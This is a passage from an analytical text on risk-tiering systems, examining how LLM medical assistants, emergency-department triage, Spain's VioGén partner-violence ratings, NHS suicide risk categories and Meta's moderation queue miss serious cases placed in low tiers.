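Written vignettes present the relevant facts in an orderly way, which real people often don't. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to choose a level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

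When the models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming relevant conditions.

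Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full text. People included one in their final answer about half as often as the models mentioned one. Choosing was difficult because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of the suggestions were correct.

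When a housing association's software sets the priority itself, the information missing from people's reports matters more. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

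Participants in every group, including the control group, tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. So when a tenant calls a problem minor, that is poor evidence that it is. The participants were reading about someone else's symptoms, and people who are ill might describe their own more fully, or might be too frightened or confused to. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing facts. Family doctor Kenny Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that chatbots need to get much better at asking for information that patients may not realise is relevant. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' retest, 37% of free-text answers included at least one question for the patient.

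AI systems that simulate patients are a poor substitute for people in such tests. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the simulated participants chose the right level of care 57% of the time, and their results for each scenario only weakly predicted how real people had done.

### Whether a system can find its own errors

Outside medicine, Pokharel and colleagues tested whether language models rank homeless households consistently for scarce services. They asked three models to compare cases two at a time and combined the answers into a list. A model might put household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. No ranking can match all three judgments, so each household's place depends on how the software resolves the conflict.

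They counted these loops using a coefficient, ζ. For long lists it is approximately

ζ = 1 − 4r

where r is the share of all groups of three that form a loop. A perfectly consistent judge scores 1. Someone who tossed a coin for every comparison would create loops in about a quarter of the groups and score about zero. Pokharel and colleagues also repeated the whole process to see how similar the rankings were from one run to the next. Across several groups of homeless people and a set of emergency patients, Llama produced the fewest loops, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs. An organisation that checked only one of these measures could pick the wrong model.

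Both checks can reveal random error in a judge, but not consistent bias. The health-spending score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would pass both, because sorting patients by a fixed number never creates a loop and gives the same order every time.

Simply asking ChatGPT Health how confident it was did not help to identify the cases it had misjudged. Its stated confidence averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, according to the replies in the peer-review file. That small gap seems to reflect some vignettes being easier than others, because confidence did not predict accuracy within a vignette.

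Probabilities that software computes for each possible answer have worked better. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), the error rate was 7.3% across 1,218 answers and fell to 2.6% when the least confident 20% were set aside. That fifth contained about 64 of the 89 errors, while a random fifth would contain about 18. *HARISSA* (2026) reports a smaller gain on medical exam questions, where passing 8.7% of them to a person removed 32% of the wrong answers.

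Low confidence is therefore a useful reason to move a case out of the low tier, but the errors that remain there are the ones made with high confidence. People may find those especially hard to question. *ConfTriage* (2026), a study of software that sorts lung nodules, warns that a model's language can be persuasive even when the model is wrong, and one of Bean and colleagues' participants explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A confidence score also applies only to the question the system was asked. The association's software could correctly classify a message as being about damp, with 99% confidence, but have no information about the child with asthma who sleeps in the room.

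## Hospital records of emergency patients given too low a priority

Hospital records can help show how a wrong priority affects people, whereas written test cases can show only that a system picked the wrong one. Emergency departments rate patients soon after they arrive, and most patients eventually see a doctor whatever their rating, so the records include outcomes for low tiers as well as high ones. In most of these records, a nurse rather than an AI system chose the tier.

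### The Emergency Severity Index

Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which dates from 1998. A triage nurse asks about symptoms, checks vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, and puts the patient in one of five levels. The nurse assigns levels I and II by how much danger the patient is in, and the lower three by how many kinds of "resources" the nurse expects the patient to need. Blood tests, X-rays and intravenous fluids each count as one kind, while pills and crutches don't count. Someone with a sore wrist who needs only an X-ray belongs in level IV.

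Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, measured how often nurses choose the wrong level by comparing each patient's level with the treatment that followed. Five emergency physicians and three nurses ranked treatments by how critical they were. The top group consists of life-saving steps taken within an hour of arrival, such as putting a patient on a ventilator or admitting them to intensive care. The second group includes the same steps taken later, and certain urgent drugs. A computer then applied rules based on this ranking to the hospitals' electronic records.

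| Level | Who belongs there | Share of adult visits | What counts as undertriage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Needs a life-saving step at once | 0.6% | Not possible |
| II | High-risk, confused or in severe pain | 17.5% | A life-saving step within an hour |
| III | Needs two or more kinds of resource | 61.4% | Any treatment in the top two groups |
| IV | Needs one kind | 19.7% | More than one kind, any critical treatment, or admission |
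| V | Needs none | 0.8% | Any resource, any critical treatment, or admission |

Pairs of clinicians who read 200 records without seeing the computer's classifications agreed with them 96% of the time. But both the clinicians' and the computer's classifications were based on the care that followed the nurse's choice of level, and that care depends partly on the level. A doctor may order more tests for a patient because the nurse chose level II, which makes that level look right. A level IV patient may go home without the test that would have shown the level was wrong, and is then counted as correctly triaged. This is a milder form of the selective-labels problem because doctors see nearly everyone, though they don't investigate everyone equally. The study also excluded people who left before a clinician saw them.

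The one-hour rule also makes a patient's classification depend on how quickly staff act. A level II patient who goes on a ventilator after 50 minutes counts as undertriaged, but the same patient counts as correctly triaged if the staff take 70 minutes.

### A third of the urgent patients

The study covered 5.3 million adult visits between 2016 and 2020 to 21 emergency departments in northern California, all belonging to Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital system. By the study's rules, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of patients and overtriaged 28.9%.

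The 3.3% includes many mistakes that probably did little harm, such as assigning level IV to a patient who turned out to need a blood test as well as an X-ray. Sax and colleagues classed only about a third of the undertriage as "meaningful". But of the patients who went on to have a treatment in the top two groups, nurses had put only 65.9% in level I or II.

The published figures imply that about 164,000 patients, roughly 3% of all visits, were in this high-acuity group, and that nurses put about 56,000 of them in levels III to V. These mistakes, made in about 1% of all visits, left a third of the most urgent patients in the lower levels. The misplaced patients included people with strokes in level IV and people with septic shock in level III. Nurses did better with patients who needed a life-saving intervention within the first hour. They put 14% of these patients in levels III to V, although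 they put another 47% in level II instead of level I.

This is close to the earlier worked example, in which 0.5% of low-tier cases made up a third of the serious cases. In the Kaiser records, about one patient in nine in the top two levels was high-acuity, compared with about one in 78 in the lower three, so the nurses sorted patients far better than chance. A second check of everyone in the lower three levels would cover about 78 patients for each high-acuity patient it could find.

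Some of the 56,000 may have become ill after the nurse saw them. Nearly 12,000 undertriaged level III patients received concentrated glucose, a treatment for dangerously low blood sugar, and over half of them were taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug. Sax and colleagues suggest that a level II rating might have led to earlier glucose checks and meals. If so, the level III rating helped cause the emergencies that later counted as evidence of undertriage.

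Nurses set a patient's priority too high almost nine times as often as they set it too low, perhaps because they are trained to avoid missing sick patients. They also have only a few minutes per patient. Tina Vitale, who runs one of the departments, describes nurses in Kaiser Permanente's *Widely used triage method overestimates severity* as choosing who gets a bed while facing "a sea of other people presenting for care".

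### An eight-minute delay

A follow-up study, *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2026), used nearly all the same visits to measure how the wrong triage level affected patients. Undertriaged high-acuity patients had an 8-minute delay in care compared with correctly triaged ones, after adjusting for other differences. Overtriaged low-acuity patients had a 3-minute delay and spent 42 minutes longer in the department than correctly triaged ones, possibly because they were not sent to a fast-track area for minor problems.

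The study also tracked intensive care admissions and short-term deaths, but its published summary gives figures only for time. A raw difference in either outcome would be hard to interpret, because undertriaged patients had more chronic illness than correctly triaged ones, and because admission to intensive care is one of the events that make a patient high-acuity under the study's rules. The 8-minute figure is therefore good evidence that undertriage usually causes little delay in these hospitals, but weak evidence about how many deaths it causes.

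Eight minutes is much less than a simple queueing model would predict. In the earlier example, a mislabelled urgent case under strict priority waited over 100 minutes longer than a correctly labelled one. Official targets also suggest a large gap. *Undertriage of geriatric trauma patients in the emergency department* describes Poland's national triage scheme as an adaptation of the ESI. The scheme allows a maximum wait of 10 minutes at the second level and 60 at the third.

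One likely reason is that emergency departments don't run strict priority queues. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports waiting times for children with mental health or behavioural symptoms at 15 American departments. The median wait to see a clinician was 35 minutes in triage levels I and II, 42 in level III, and 40 in levels IV and V. The differences were larger among the children who waited longest. A quarter of those in level III waited more than 95 minutes, while a quarter of those in levels I and II waited more than 66. An average delay of a few minutes could therefore include some very long delays.

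Another reason is that some tests don't depend on the priority level. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,929 patients at the same 21 departments who had a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a torn aorta or a major heart attack. The table gives typical times from arrival, in minutes, after adjustment.

| Condition and step | Correctly triaged | Undertriaged |
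| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain haemorrhage: doctor orders a scan | 13 | 15 |
| Brain haemorrhage: doctor orders a blood pressure drug | 85 | 118 |
| Torn aorta: doctor orders a scan | 37 | 46 |
| Torn aorta: doctor orders a beta blocker | 31 | 48 |
| Torn aorta: patient leaves the department | 295 | 359 |
| Heart attack: doctor or nurse orders a heart tracing | under 5 | under 5 |

Nurses in these departments follow a protocol for getting a rapid heart tracing (ECG), so a patient with a heart attack gets one within minutes at any priority level. No quick universal test exists for a torn aorta, and patients with one were delayed by about an hour when their priority was too low. According to earlier research cited in the study, the death rate for tears near the heart is 0.5% to 2% per hour. If surgery was also delayed by an hour, roughly one more patient could die for every 50 to 200 with such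 tears. The delays for brain haemorrhage may matter less, since a scan two minutes later probably makes little difference, and doctors are unsure how much lowering blood pressure helps.

The 2025 comparison probably understates the delays, since many patients were counted as undertriaged because they got treatment quickly. At least 939 of the 2,175 undertriaged patients were in level II, where patients counted as undertriaged only if they had a life-saving step within an hour. For heart attacks, reaching the catheterisation laboratory within that hour met the rule. The 2026 study has a related gap, as it identifies high-acuity patients only from the care they received. It would therefore miss undertriaged patients whose illness nobody recognised.

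Staff may also notice that a patient is getting worse. A nurse walking through the waiting room can see someone turn pale, and a relative can ask for a reassessment. This could plausibly explain the short delay, but the 2023 and 2025 studies do not report how often staff moved a patient to a higher priority.

Nurses can notice when a patient in the waiting room gets worse, but an automated pipeline has no equivalent unless someone builds one. The housing association's inspectors will not happen to see that a tenant's damp is spreading, and if the low tier gets no check, nobody will reach that tenant, whether eight minutes late or at any later time. The heart tracing would be easier to copy than a nurse's observation. The association could ask every tenant who reports damp whether water is near any wiring, whatever tier the request is in. That would help with wiring, much as the tracing helps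 with heart attacks, but not with dangers that a short question can't reveal.

These delays show the effect of giving patients too low a priority, but not the effect of tiering itself, because none of the studies included a department that saw patients in order of arrival.

### Which patients nurses undertriage

In the adult study, nurses undertriaged 4.0% of Black patients and 3.1% of White patients. After adjustment for age, illness, vital signs, hospital and other factors, Black patients' risk was still 18.5% higher than White patients', and Black men's was 41% higher than White women's. The risk was also about 30% higher for people taking insulin or similar drugs and 37% higher for people who had recently been in intensive care. Hospital computers already hold records of patients' drugs and recent intensive care, so software could show them to the nurse. Undertriage rates varied threefold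 between departments, although all used the same index.

Sax and colleagues found that patients aged 80 and over were about a third less likely to be undertriaged than those under 30. But Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, examined 418,025 stays at an academic hospital and found that patients aged 80 and over had about twice the risk of death in hospital or intensive care within 24 hours as younger adults at the same triage level.

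These findings are compatible. Nurses may put more old people in the high levels, and so miss fewer of them, while the old people in each level are still sicker than the young ones. The definitions also differ, since Nguyen counted deaths directly and Sax and colleagues relied mainly on treatment. An organisation that checked only how often it undertriaged each group would not notice that some groups were sicker than others within the same tier.

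Triage ratings were less accurate for children than for adults. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) applied similar rules to about a million children's visits at the same Kaiser departments. Nurses undertriaged 7.4% of the visits, overtriaged 58.5%, and assigned the right level to only about a third. After adjustment, undertriage was more common among Asian, Black and Hispanic children than among White children, and among children with other illnesses.

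Most of this evidence comes from one health system over the same five years, and from a version of the ESI that has since been replaced. About four-fifths of the adult visits were by Kaiser members, whose records are unusually complete, and nurses undertriaged non-members more often. Hoffmann and colleagues' study is a useful check because it covers 15 departments across the country from 2021 to 2023 and uses the newer version. Of 74,564 visits by children with behavioural symptoms, 8.5% were undertriaged and 57.1% overtriaged, similar to the Kaiser results for children in general.

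In that study, the raw rates of undertriage were almost the same for Hispanic children (8.1% of visits), Black children (8.3%) and White children (8.5%). But after adjustment for hospital, age, time of arrival and other factors, the odds of undertriage rather than correct triage were 46% higher for Hispanic children and 28% higher for Black children than for White children. The adjusted odds were also 31% higher for families who preferred Spanish than for those who preferred English, and the raw rates differed too (10.4% compared with 8.3%).

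Hospitals differ in how often they undertriage, which may explain the change. Hispanic and Black children could attend hospitals with lower undertriage rates and still be undertriaged more often than similar White children at the same hospital. An auditor who compared only the raw rates would have missed this disparity.

Biased triage or too little use of interpreters could explain the adjusted gaps. Hoffmann and colleagues add that biased treatment after triage could produce similar gaps. Their rules count certain sedating injections as emergency drugs, so if staff were quicker to sedate some groups of children, those children could count as undertriaged even if the nurse had rated them fairly.

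The rules also miss much of what makes these visits urgent. The ESI handbook puts patients who are a danger to themselves or others in level II, and 83.5% of the children were placed in that level. ALiEM, a teaching site for emergency clinicians, gives the example of a quiet, cooperative 14-year-old girl with suicidal thoughts. If a nurse had put her in level IV and she had gone home after one psychiatric consultation, with normal vital signs and no severe pain, the rules would have counted her as correctly triaged, because the records do not capture her danger to herself. If the nurse had put her in level II, the rules might well have counted her as overtriaged. The 8.5% is therefore a poor guide to how often nurses miss a child at risk of suicide.

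### Field studies of AI-assisted triage

Hospitals have begun to give triage nurses AI recommendations. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, 2026) evaluated one such tool, TriageGO, at three American emergency departments, comparing the 180 days before each adopted it with the 180 days after. The tool uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and medical problems to estimate the chances of critical illness, emergency surgery and admission. It then recommends a triage level and explains why, but the nurse makes the final decision.

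After the change, the share of patients in levels IV and V rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share in level III fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The number in the top two levels stayed at about 22,700, although total visits grew by 9%. The median stay fell by 19 minutes, from 311 to 292, and Levin attributes about 16 of those minutes to the tool.

Moving patients down from level III could help them. In these departments, as in many others, level III patients tend to wait longest, because the sickest go first and the mildest go to a fast track with its own staff and space. But the evaluation measures time and money, not undertriage, so it can't show whether the extra patients in levels IV and V belonged there. A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out the effects of other changes at the hospitals. The hospitals had a financial reason to like the result, since shorter stays made room for more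 visits and revenue rose by $15.4 million. Levin works for Danaher, the group behind the tool.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) is a weaker study but reports a larger effect. It compared an AI system called Infermedica with the ESI and the Manchester Triage System, a European scheme, using 6,000 patients for each at one Istanbul hospital. Patients in the AI group had the shortest waits, and 4.4% of them had complications, compared with 7.2% under the ESI and 10.3% under the Manchester system. Their odds of dying in the department were 39% lower than under the ESI.

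Those differences are too large to accept without question. Boğa excluded patients who needed immediate life-saving treatment, for whom minutes matter most, and the Kaiser results suggest that a wrong level usually causes only a short delay. The paper describes its design as randomised in some places and observational in others. Its ethics approval came seven months after the last patient's visit and describes an analysis of routine records, which is hard to reconcile with assigning nurses to different systems. If the three groups did share the same doctors, shorter waits in one group could also have come partly from longer waits in the others.

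Some studies outside emergency departments count undertriage directly. An October 2026 review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found undertriage rates from 2% to 17.2%, though the study with the lowest rate may have counted only harmful cases. None of the reviewed studies reported a serious injury or death caused by AI triage, but they were small and could have missed rare harm. The 2% rate came from 581 assessments, and another study, which found no life-threatening symptoms among its undertriaged patients, had only 14 such patients. Patients also don't always act on the rating. In one of the reviewed studies, 53% of those whom the software rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours.

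## Reviews of deaths among people rated low risk

A death review starts with people who have died and examines how officials had rated their risk. Such reviews often find that most of the dead had low ratings, which seems to prove that tiering fails. Two well-known examples cover women in Spain killed by partners or former partners, and mental health patients in the UK who died by suicide.

### How VioGén sets protection

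Spain's Interior Ministry introduced VioGén, a national system for tracking partner violence against women, in 2007. Police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. When a woman reports an attack or a threat, an officer answers 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the man used a weapon and whether she has told him she wants to leave. Software weights each "yes" and adds up the weights. Until 2025, the total determined which of five risk levels her case received: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme.

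Officers can raise the software's risk level but not lower it, and they rarely raise it. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) cites a 2014 finding that officers kept the software's level in 95% of cases.

Protection depends on the risk level. Police may guard a woman at the extreme level round the clock, and at the high level they may escort her or track the man's movements. Women at the lowest levels mostly get follow-up calls. The deadline for reassessing a case is 72 hours at the extreme level, a week at high, 30 days at medium and 60 days at low.

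The developers chose the cut-offs between levels partly to limit how many dangerous cases were missed and partly to match the resources available for protection. Eticas objects that a woman's rating therefore depends on police budgets as well as on the danger she faces. This is hard to avoid in any system with a fixed budget, but a judge who reads a label such as "negligible risk" may take it as a statement about the man, not knowing that staffing helped determine it.

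### Where the killings were

In 2024 The Star carried a New York Times investigation of VioGén. Spain then had 92,000 active cases, 83% of them rated negligible or low risk. Partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. The ministry would not disclose those women's ratings, but the Times found ratings for 98 women in a judicial agency's reports from 2010 to 2022. Of the 98, 55 had been rated negligible or low risk.

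The two lowest levels thus had 83% of the cases and 56% of the reviewed deaths. The higher levels had about 3.8 times as many reviewed deaths per case. The ratings did identify women in more danger, but most of the reviewed deaths were still among women with low ratings, as in Rose's prevention paradox.

The 3.8 is only a rough guide, because the deaths and the cases come from different periods. In earlier data from Eticas, the share of cases at the two lowest levels fell from 94% in 2015 to 87% in 2021. With those shares, the death rate at the higher levels would be between 5 and 13 times the rate at the two lowest. The 98 women are also not a random sample of the 247. According to the ministry, some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and in others the killer was a different partner from the one the police had assessed.

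AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes a leaked judicial document about 15 women who were killed in 2014 after reporting a man to the police. Fourteen of them (93%) had low or "non-specific" ratings, which is about what one would expect if the ratings were unrelated to who would be killed. Fifteen deaths are too few to be conclusive, and the larger set of 98 looks much more favourable to VioGén.

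Most repeat attacks that women survive probably also happen to those rated negligible or low risk. About 8% of women rated negligible and 14% of those rated low reported being harmed again. The ministry puts the overall rate at about 15%, so if cases were spread across the levels as they were in 2021, these two groups would account for nearly two-thirds of all repeat attacks.

### How a low rating spreads

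Individual cases show how a low rating can weaken other safeguards. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville after her husband punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. A judge, who was supposed to be an independent check on the police assessment, then refused her a restraining order, citing the rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, her husband killed her. Her family won a verdict against the state in 2020.

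In January 2022, police accepted a low risk rating for Lobna Hemid, and she got a restraining order a few days later. Her husband moved to within 500 metres of her home and kept threatening her. When her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help, he was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Her husband killed her seven weeks after the assessment, within the 60 days allowed for reassessing a low-risk case.

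Hemid had been tired during the police interview and wanted to go home. Her neighbours told the Times that nobody had interviewed them. Another woman, Luz, got several low ratings because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her rating rose to extreme and she got round-the-clock protection. Her case suggests that some undertriage happens because the police don't hear the full story, which better weights would not fix.

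María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga's gender violence court, says in the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* that she sometimes grants restraining orders to women even when VioGén rates their risk as negligible or low. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has systematically studied how VioGén influences the courts or the police.

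### The ministry's figures and the Eticas audit

The ministry calls it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has helped reduce violence against women. By its figures, repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007.

Other changes could explain this large fall. Spain was implementing a broad new law on gender violence, and the number of active cases rose by a third between 2015 and 2021. If many of the additional cases were milder, the rate would have fallen even if no woman became safer. VioGén also gave police forces shared records and a routine of checking on women after a report. These could have produced the whole improvement without any ranking, so the figures are better evidence for follow-up than for tiering.

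Eticas had offered the ministry a free, confidential audit, but it never went ahead, so Eticas used public court records and interviews instead. It identified 126 women who were killed between 2009 and 2019 after reporting violence, 71 of whom had no protection order. Eticas calls these 71 cases false negatives and says VioGén had rated the women as negligible or low risk. But judges grant protection orders, and the records did not include VioGén ratings. The 71 women make up 56% of the total, the same share as in the Times's count, but the two figures measure different things, so neither confirms the other.

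Eticas also concludes that VioGén systematically gave lower ratings to women without children. Its evidence is that 6 of 21 childless women had protection orders, compared with 48 of 100 mothers. Chance could explain that gap, which is again in protection orders rather than ratings. The interviews are more useful. Over 80% of the 31 women Eticas interviewed described problems with the questionnaire, such as having to answer it while in shock, and 35% had never learned their rating. Eticas found these women through a survivors' foundation, so the percentages may not hold for other women.

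Juan José López-Ossorio, who helped create VioGén and leads the ministry's research on gender violence, dismissed the audit because Eticas had not used VioGén data. His criticism of the results is fair, but the ministry has the data and could publish the ratings of all the women who were killed.

### The 2025 revision

In October 2024 the ministry launched VioGén 2, which has more questions, recalibrated weights and links to more databases, including prison and court records (Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory, 2025). New rules for using it, in effect since 1 July 2025, abolish the "negligible" level and split the low level according to whether a court has measures in force against the man. They also keep the most dangerous cases from dropping quickly to a lower level (Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory, 2025). The overhaul followed criticism of the system,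 but officials quoted in The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) said they had planned it long before.

Abolishing the negligible-risk rating did not in itself move anyone out of the bottom tier. In Navarre, 80% of active cases were at the two lowest levels in February 2025. That October, 84% were at the new lowest level, according to Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025). The change helps women who would once have been rated negligible risk only if police now do more for them.

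Police rated 85% of active cases nationally as low risk in October 2025. *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026) reports that a year later the share was 83.7%, or 89,541 of 106,992 cases. The number of medium-risk cases rose by 11% over the same year. These counts don't measure how many men attacked again.

The number of killings is also a poor way to judge the revision. Spain recorded 48 in 2025, according to Ministerio de Igualdad's *Principales datos Diciembre 2025* (2025), and 47 in 2026 up to 23 November. Only 13 of those 47 women had previously reported violence, so a change in how VioGén rates women could have had little effect on the total. Eight of the 47 had restraining orders in force when they died, and better ratings alone would not have enforced those orders.

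### Suicides among patients rated low risk

NHS England has drawn a stronger conclusion from a similar pattern, which its guidance for mental health staff, *Staying safe from suicide*, calls the "low-risk paradox". According to the guidance, about five people in contact with mental health services die by suicide in the UK every day, and staff had rated four of the five as low or no risk at their last contact.

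The figure comes from the National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health, which collects information on every suicide by a recent patient. *Annual Report 2026* (Appleby, Kapur and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 81%, or 11,750 patients who died between 2013 and 2023. The share did not change over that period. Nearly half of all the patients who died had been in contact with services in the week before.

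NHS England argues that the paradox shows risk ratings "don't work". The 81% alone doesn't establish this, because it excludes the ratings of patients who lived. If staff rated 81% of all patients as low or no risk, the ratings had no predictive value, but if they rated 95% that way, patients with higher ratings were about 4.5 times as likely to die as the rest. Care may also have kept some patients with higher ratings alive, which would increase the low-rated share of the deaths.

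### Why rare deaths are so hard to predict

The better argument against these ratings is that suicide and partner homicide are too rare for even a good rating to identify who will die. VioGén's homicide scale is a useful example because its developers published detailed results.

The main VioGén score predicts another attack of any kind, which is a poor proxy for murder. López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and colleagues (2021), in *Intimate partner homicide risk assessment by police in Spain*, compared 159 killings with 2,000 other cases and found that 13 of the 35 questions were associated with killing, most strongly the one about suicide threats by the man. Earlier physical violence and the use of weapons did not distinguish the killings from the other cases. Since 2019 the software has calculated a separate homicide score from the answers to those 13 questions, and a high score can raise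 a woman's risk level.

In the researchers' test, the scale put 84% of the killings in its medium or high category, along with 40% of the other cases. Of the women in those two categories, 19% had been killed. But the researchers had made killings 10% of the test sample, while according to the ministry, about 0.03% of women who report violence are killed. The table applies the test results to a million women at that lower rate.

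| Homicide scale | Women | Killed | Chance of being killed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 605,000 | 48 | 1 in 13,000 |
| Medium | 307,000 | 110 | 1 in 2,800 |
| High | 88,000 | 143 | 1 in 600 |

Women in the high category are about 20 times as likely to be killed as women in the low one, so the scale ranks danger much better than guessing. A review of the deaths would still find more than half of the victims outside the high category. Police would have to protect about 600 women in the high category to reach one who would otherwise be killed. Protecting the medium category too would cover most of the killings, but police would then have to give special protection to nearly 400,000 women.

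The scale may be less accurate in actual use. Only 28% of the women killed had reported violence beforehand. For the others, professionals filled in the questionnaire after the death, using information from fatality reviews, and knowing that the woman had been killed may have affected their answers.

Suicide is about as rare. In England in 2023, 35.5 of every 100,000 people using mental health services died by suicide, or about one in 2,800. A suicide rating as accurate as the homicide scale would give almost the same table for a year's patients. A clinician judging whether someone is in danger this week faces a much lower base rate.

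Repeat attacks are easier to predict than killings because they are much more common. López-Ossorio and colleagues report that when VioGén put a woman at one of its two highest risk levels, she was attacked again about 54% of the time. It can therefore be reasonable to tier cases by the risk of another attack, even though the same tiers miss most killings.

### England's rejection of risk categories

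The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS, tells staff not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk to predict suicide or self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. NHS England calls the practice "unacceptable" and wants hospitals to remove the categories from their record systems, partly because suicidal impulses can change within minutes, so a rating may be out of date before the patient leaves.

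Instead of rating patients, staff are to talk with each one about what makes them more or less safe. The guidance gives the example of Jamil, who attempted suicide after his business failed. His danger rises when he drinks or has migraines, and a close relationship with his brother helps to protect him. A "low risk" rating would not record these details. Staff and patient then write a safety plan together, listing warning signs, ways of coping, people and services to contact, and steps to make the patient's surroundings safer.

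But someone still has to decide who gets scarce care. If two patients need the last bed on a ward, a careful description of each does not determine which of them should have it. Even if the housing association deleted the words "low priority" from its records, its inspectors would still have only fifty hours a week. Police have the same difficulty. Francisco Javier Curto, a military police commander in Seville, told the Times that about 20 new cases of gender violence arrive there a day and that protecting every victim would be impossible.

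NHS England's answer is to base care on needs, which ranks patients differently from predicted risk of death. A patient with treatable depression may benefit more from an appointment than someone at higher predicted risk whom it would not help. Staff still have to express urgency, and the guidance suggests telling a colleague, "I'm very concerned about their safety today". This is a priority rating with a time limit, which seems better than a permanent label, but without recorded categories it will be harder to find out whom staff are turning away.

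Services can also set priorities by a patient's situation instead of a personal rating. In the UK, about 13.9 of every 10,000 discharges from psychiatric wards end in suicide within three months. That is roughly 16 times the average three-month rate for people using mental health services in England. England now requires follow-up within 72 hours of discharge, which gives every patient some attention during a dangerous period, including those who seem well.

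The results of that rule are uncertain. Among patients who died in the first week after discharge, deaths used to peak on the third and fifth days and now peak on the fourth and sixth. Appleby and colleagues worry that early follow-up has postponed some deaths without preventing them. The numbers are small, with about 20 deaths on each of the recent peak days over four years. Only 13% of all patient suicides happen within three months of discharge, so most would still happen even if this group got excellent care.

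### The people who do not die

Ángeles Carmona, who led Spain's judicial observatory on domestic violence, told AlgorithmWatch about a man in Seville with a high VioGén rating who had to wear a tracking wristband. One day police saw its signal moving quickly towards the home of the woman he had abused. They broke in just in time to stop him suffocating her with a pillow, so her case will not appear in a death review.

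Successes like this make the low tier look worse. Suppose that without protection 100 women would be killed, 60 of them at the higher levels and 40 at the lower ones. If protection prevents half of the killings at the higher levels and none at the lower, 70 women die, and 57% of them have low ratings. That percentage is almost exactly what the Times found, yet in this hypothetical case the tiers save 30 lives. Another example could produce the same percentage with tiers that save nobody. A review of deaths does not show how the same women would have fared if police had divided their time equally or relied on officers' own judgment.

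Death reviews are much better at finding particular faults. In 2018 a man in Castellón killed his two young daughters after police had rated their mother low risk and a judge, relying partly on that rating, had refused to stop his visits. VioGén's forms did not then assess the danger to children. The ministry added such an assessment in 2019, but only after this case, according to the mother's lawyer. This one case revealed the gap, regardless of what share of other deaths had low ratings.

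The ministry could test whether the tiers themselves leave women underprotected by comparing women who scored just above and just below a cut-off. In one earlier version of VioGén, a case with 21.8 points was low risk and a case with 22 was medium. Women with those scores were in nearly the same danger, but police had to reassess the low-risk case within 60 days and the medium-risk case within 30. The comparison would have to use repeat attacks, because killings are too rare, and it would not require taking protection away from anyone. If women just below the cut-off suffered many more attacks than women just above it, lowering the cut-off would probably prevent some, and the ministry could weigh that benefit against what the same officers were achieving at the higher levels.

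## Platform data on moderation by severity

Death reviews cover only the worst outcomes, and most organisations never learn what happened in the cases they did not check. Social media companies can find out more easily, because they can take a random sample of what people see and have someone judge whether it breaks the rules. Meta publishes estimates based on such samples for Facebook and Instagram. In January 2025 it cut back its checks for less serious violations, so its figures can be used to compare a low-priority tier before and after it lost some of its oversight.

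### How Meta ranks posts for review

Meta's moderators used to work mainly through posts that users had reported. According to Meta, they often spent too much time on minor or clearly harmless posts and not enough on the most dangerous ones. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes the replacement process, in which AI ranks both reported posts and posts that software has detected. It ranks them by how severe the harm could be, how fast people are sharing the post and how likely it is to break a rule.

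Software also handles many posts without human review. It may remove a post when it rates a violation as nearly certain. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that language models now also take posts out of the review queue in some circumstances, when they are "highly confident" that the posts break no rule.

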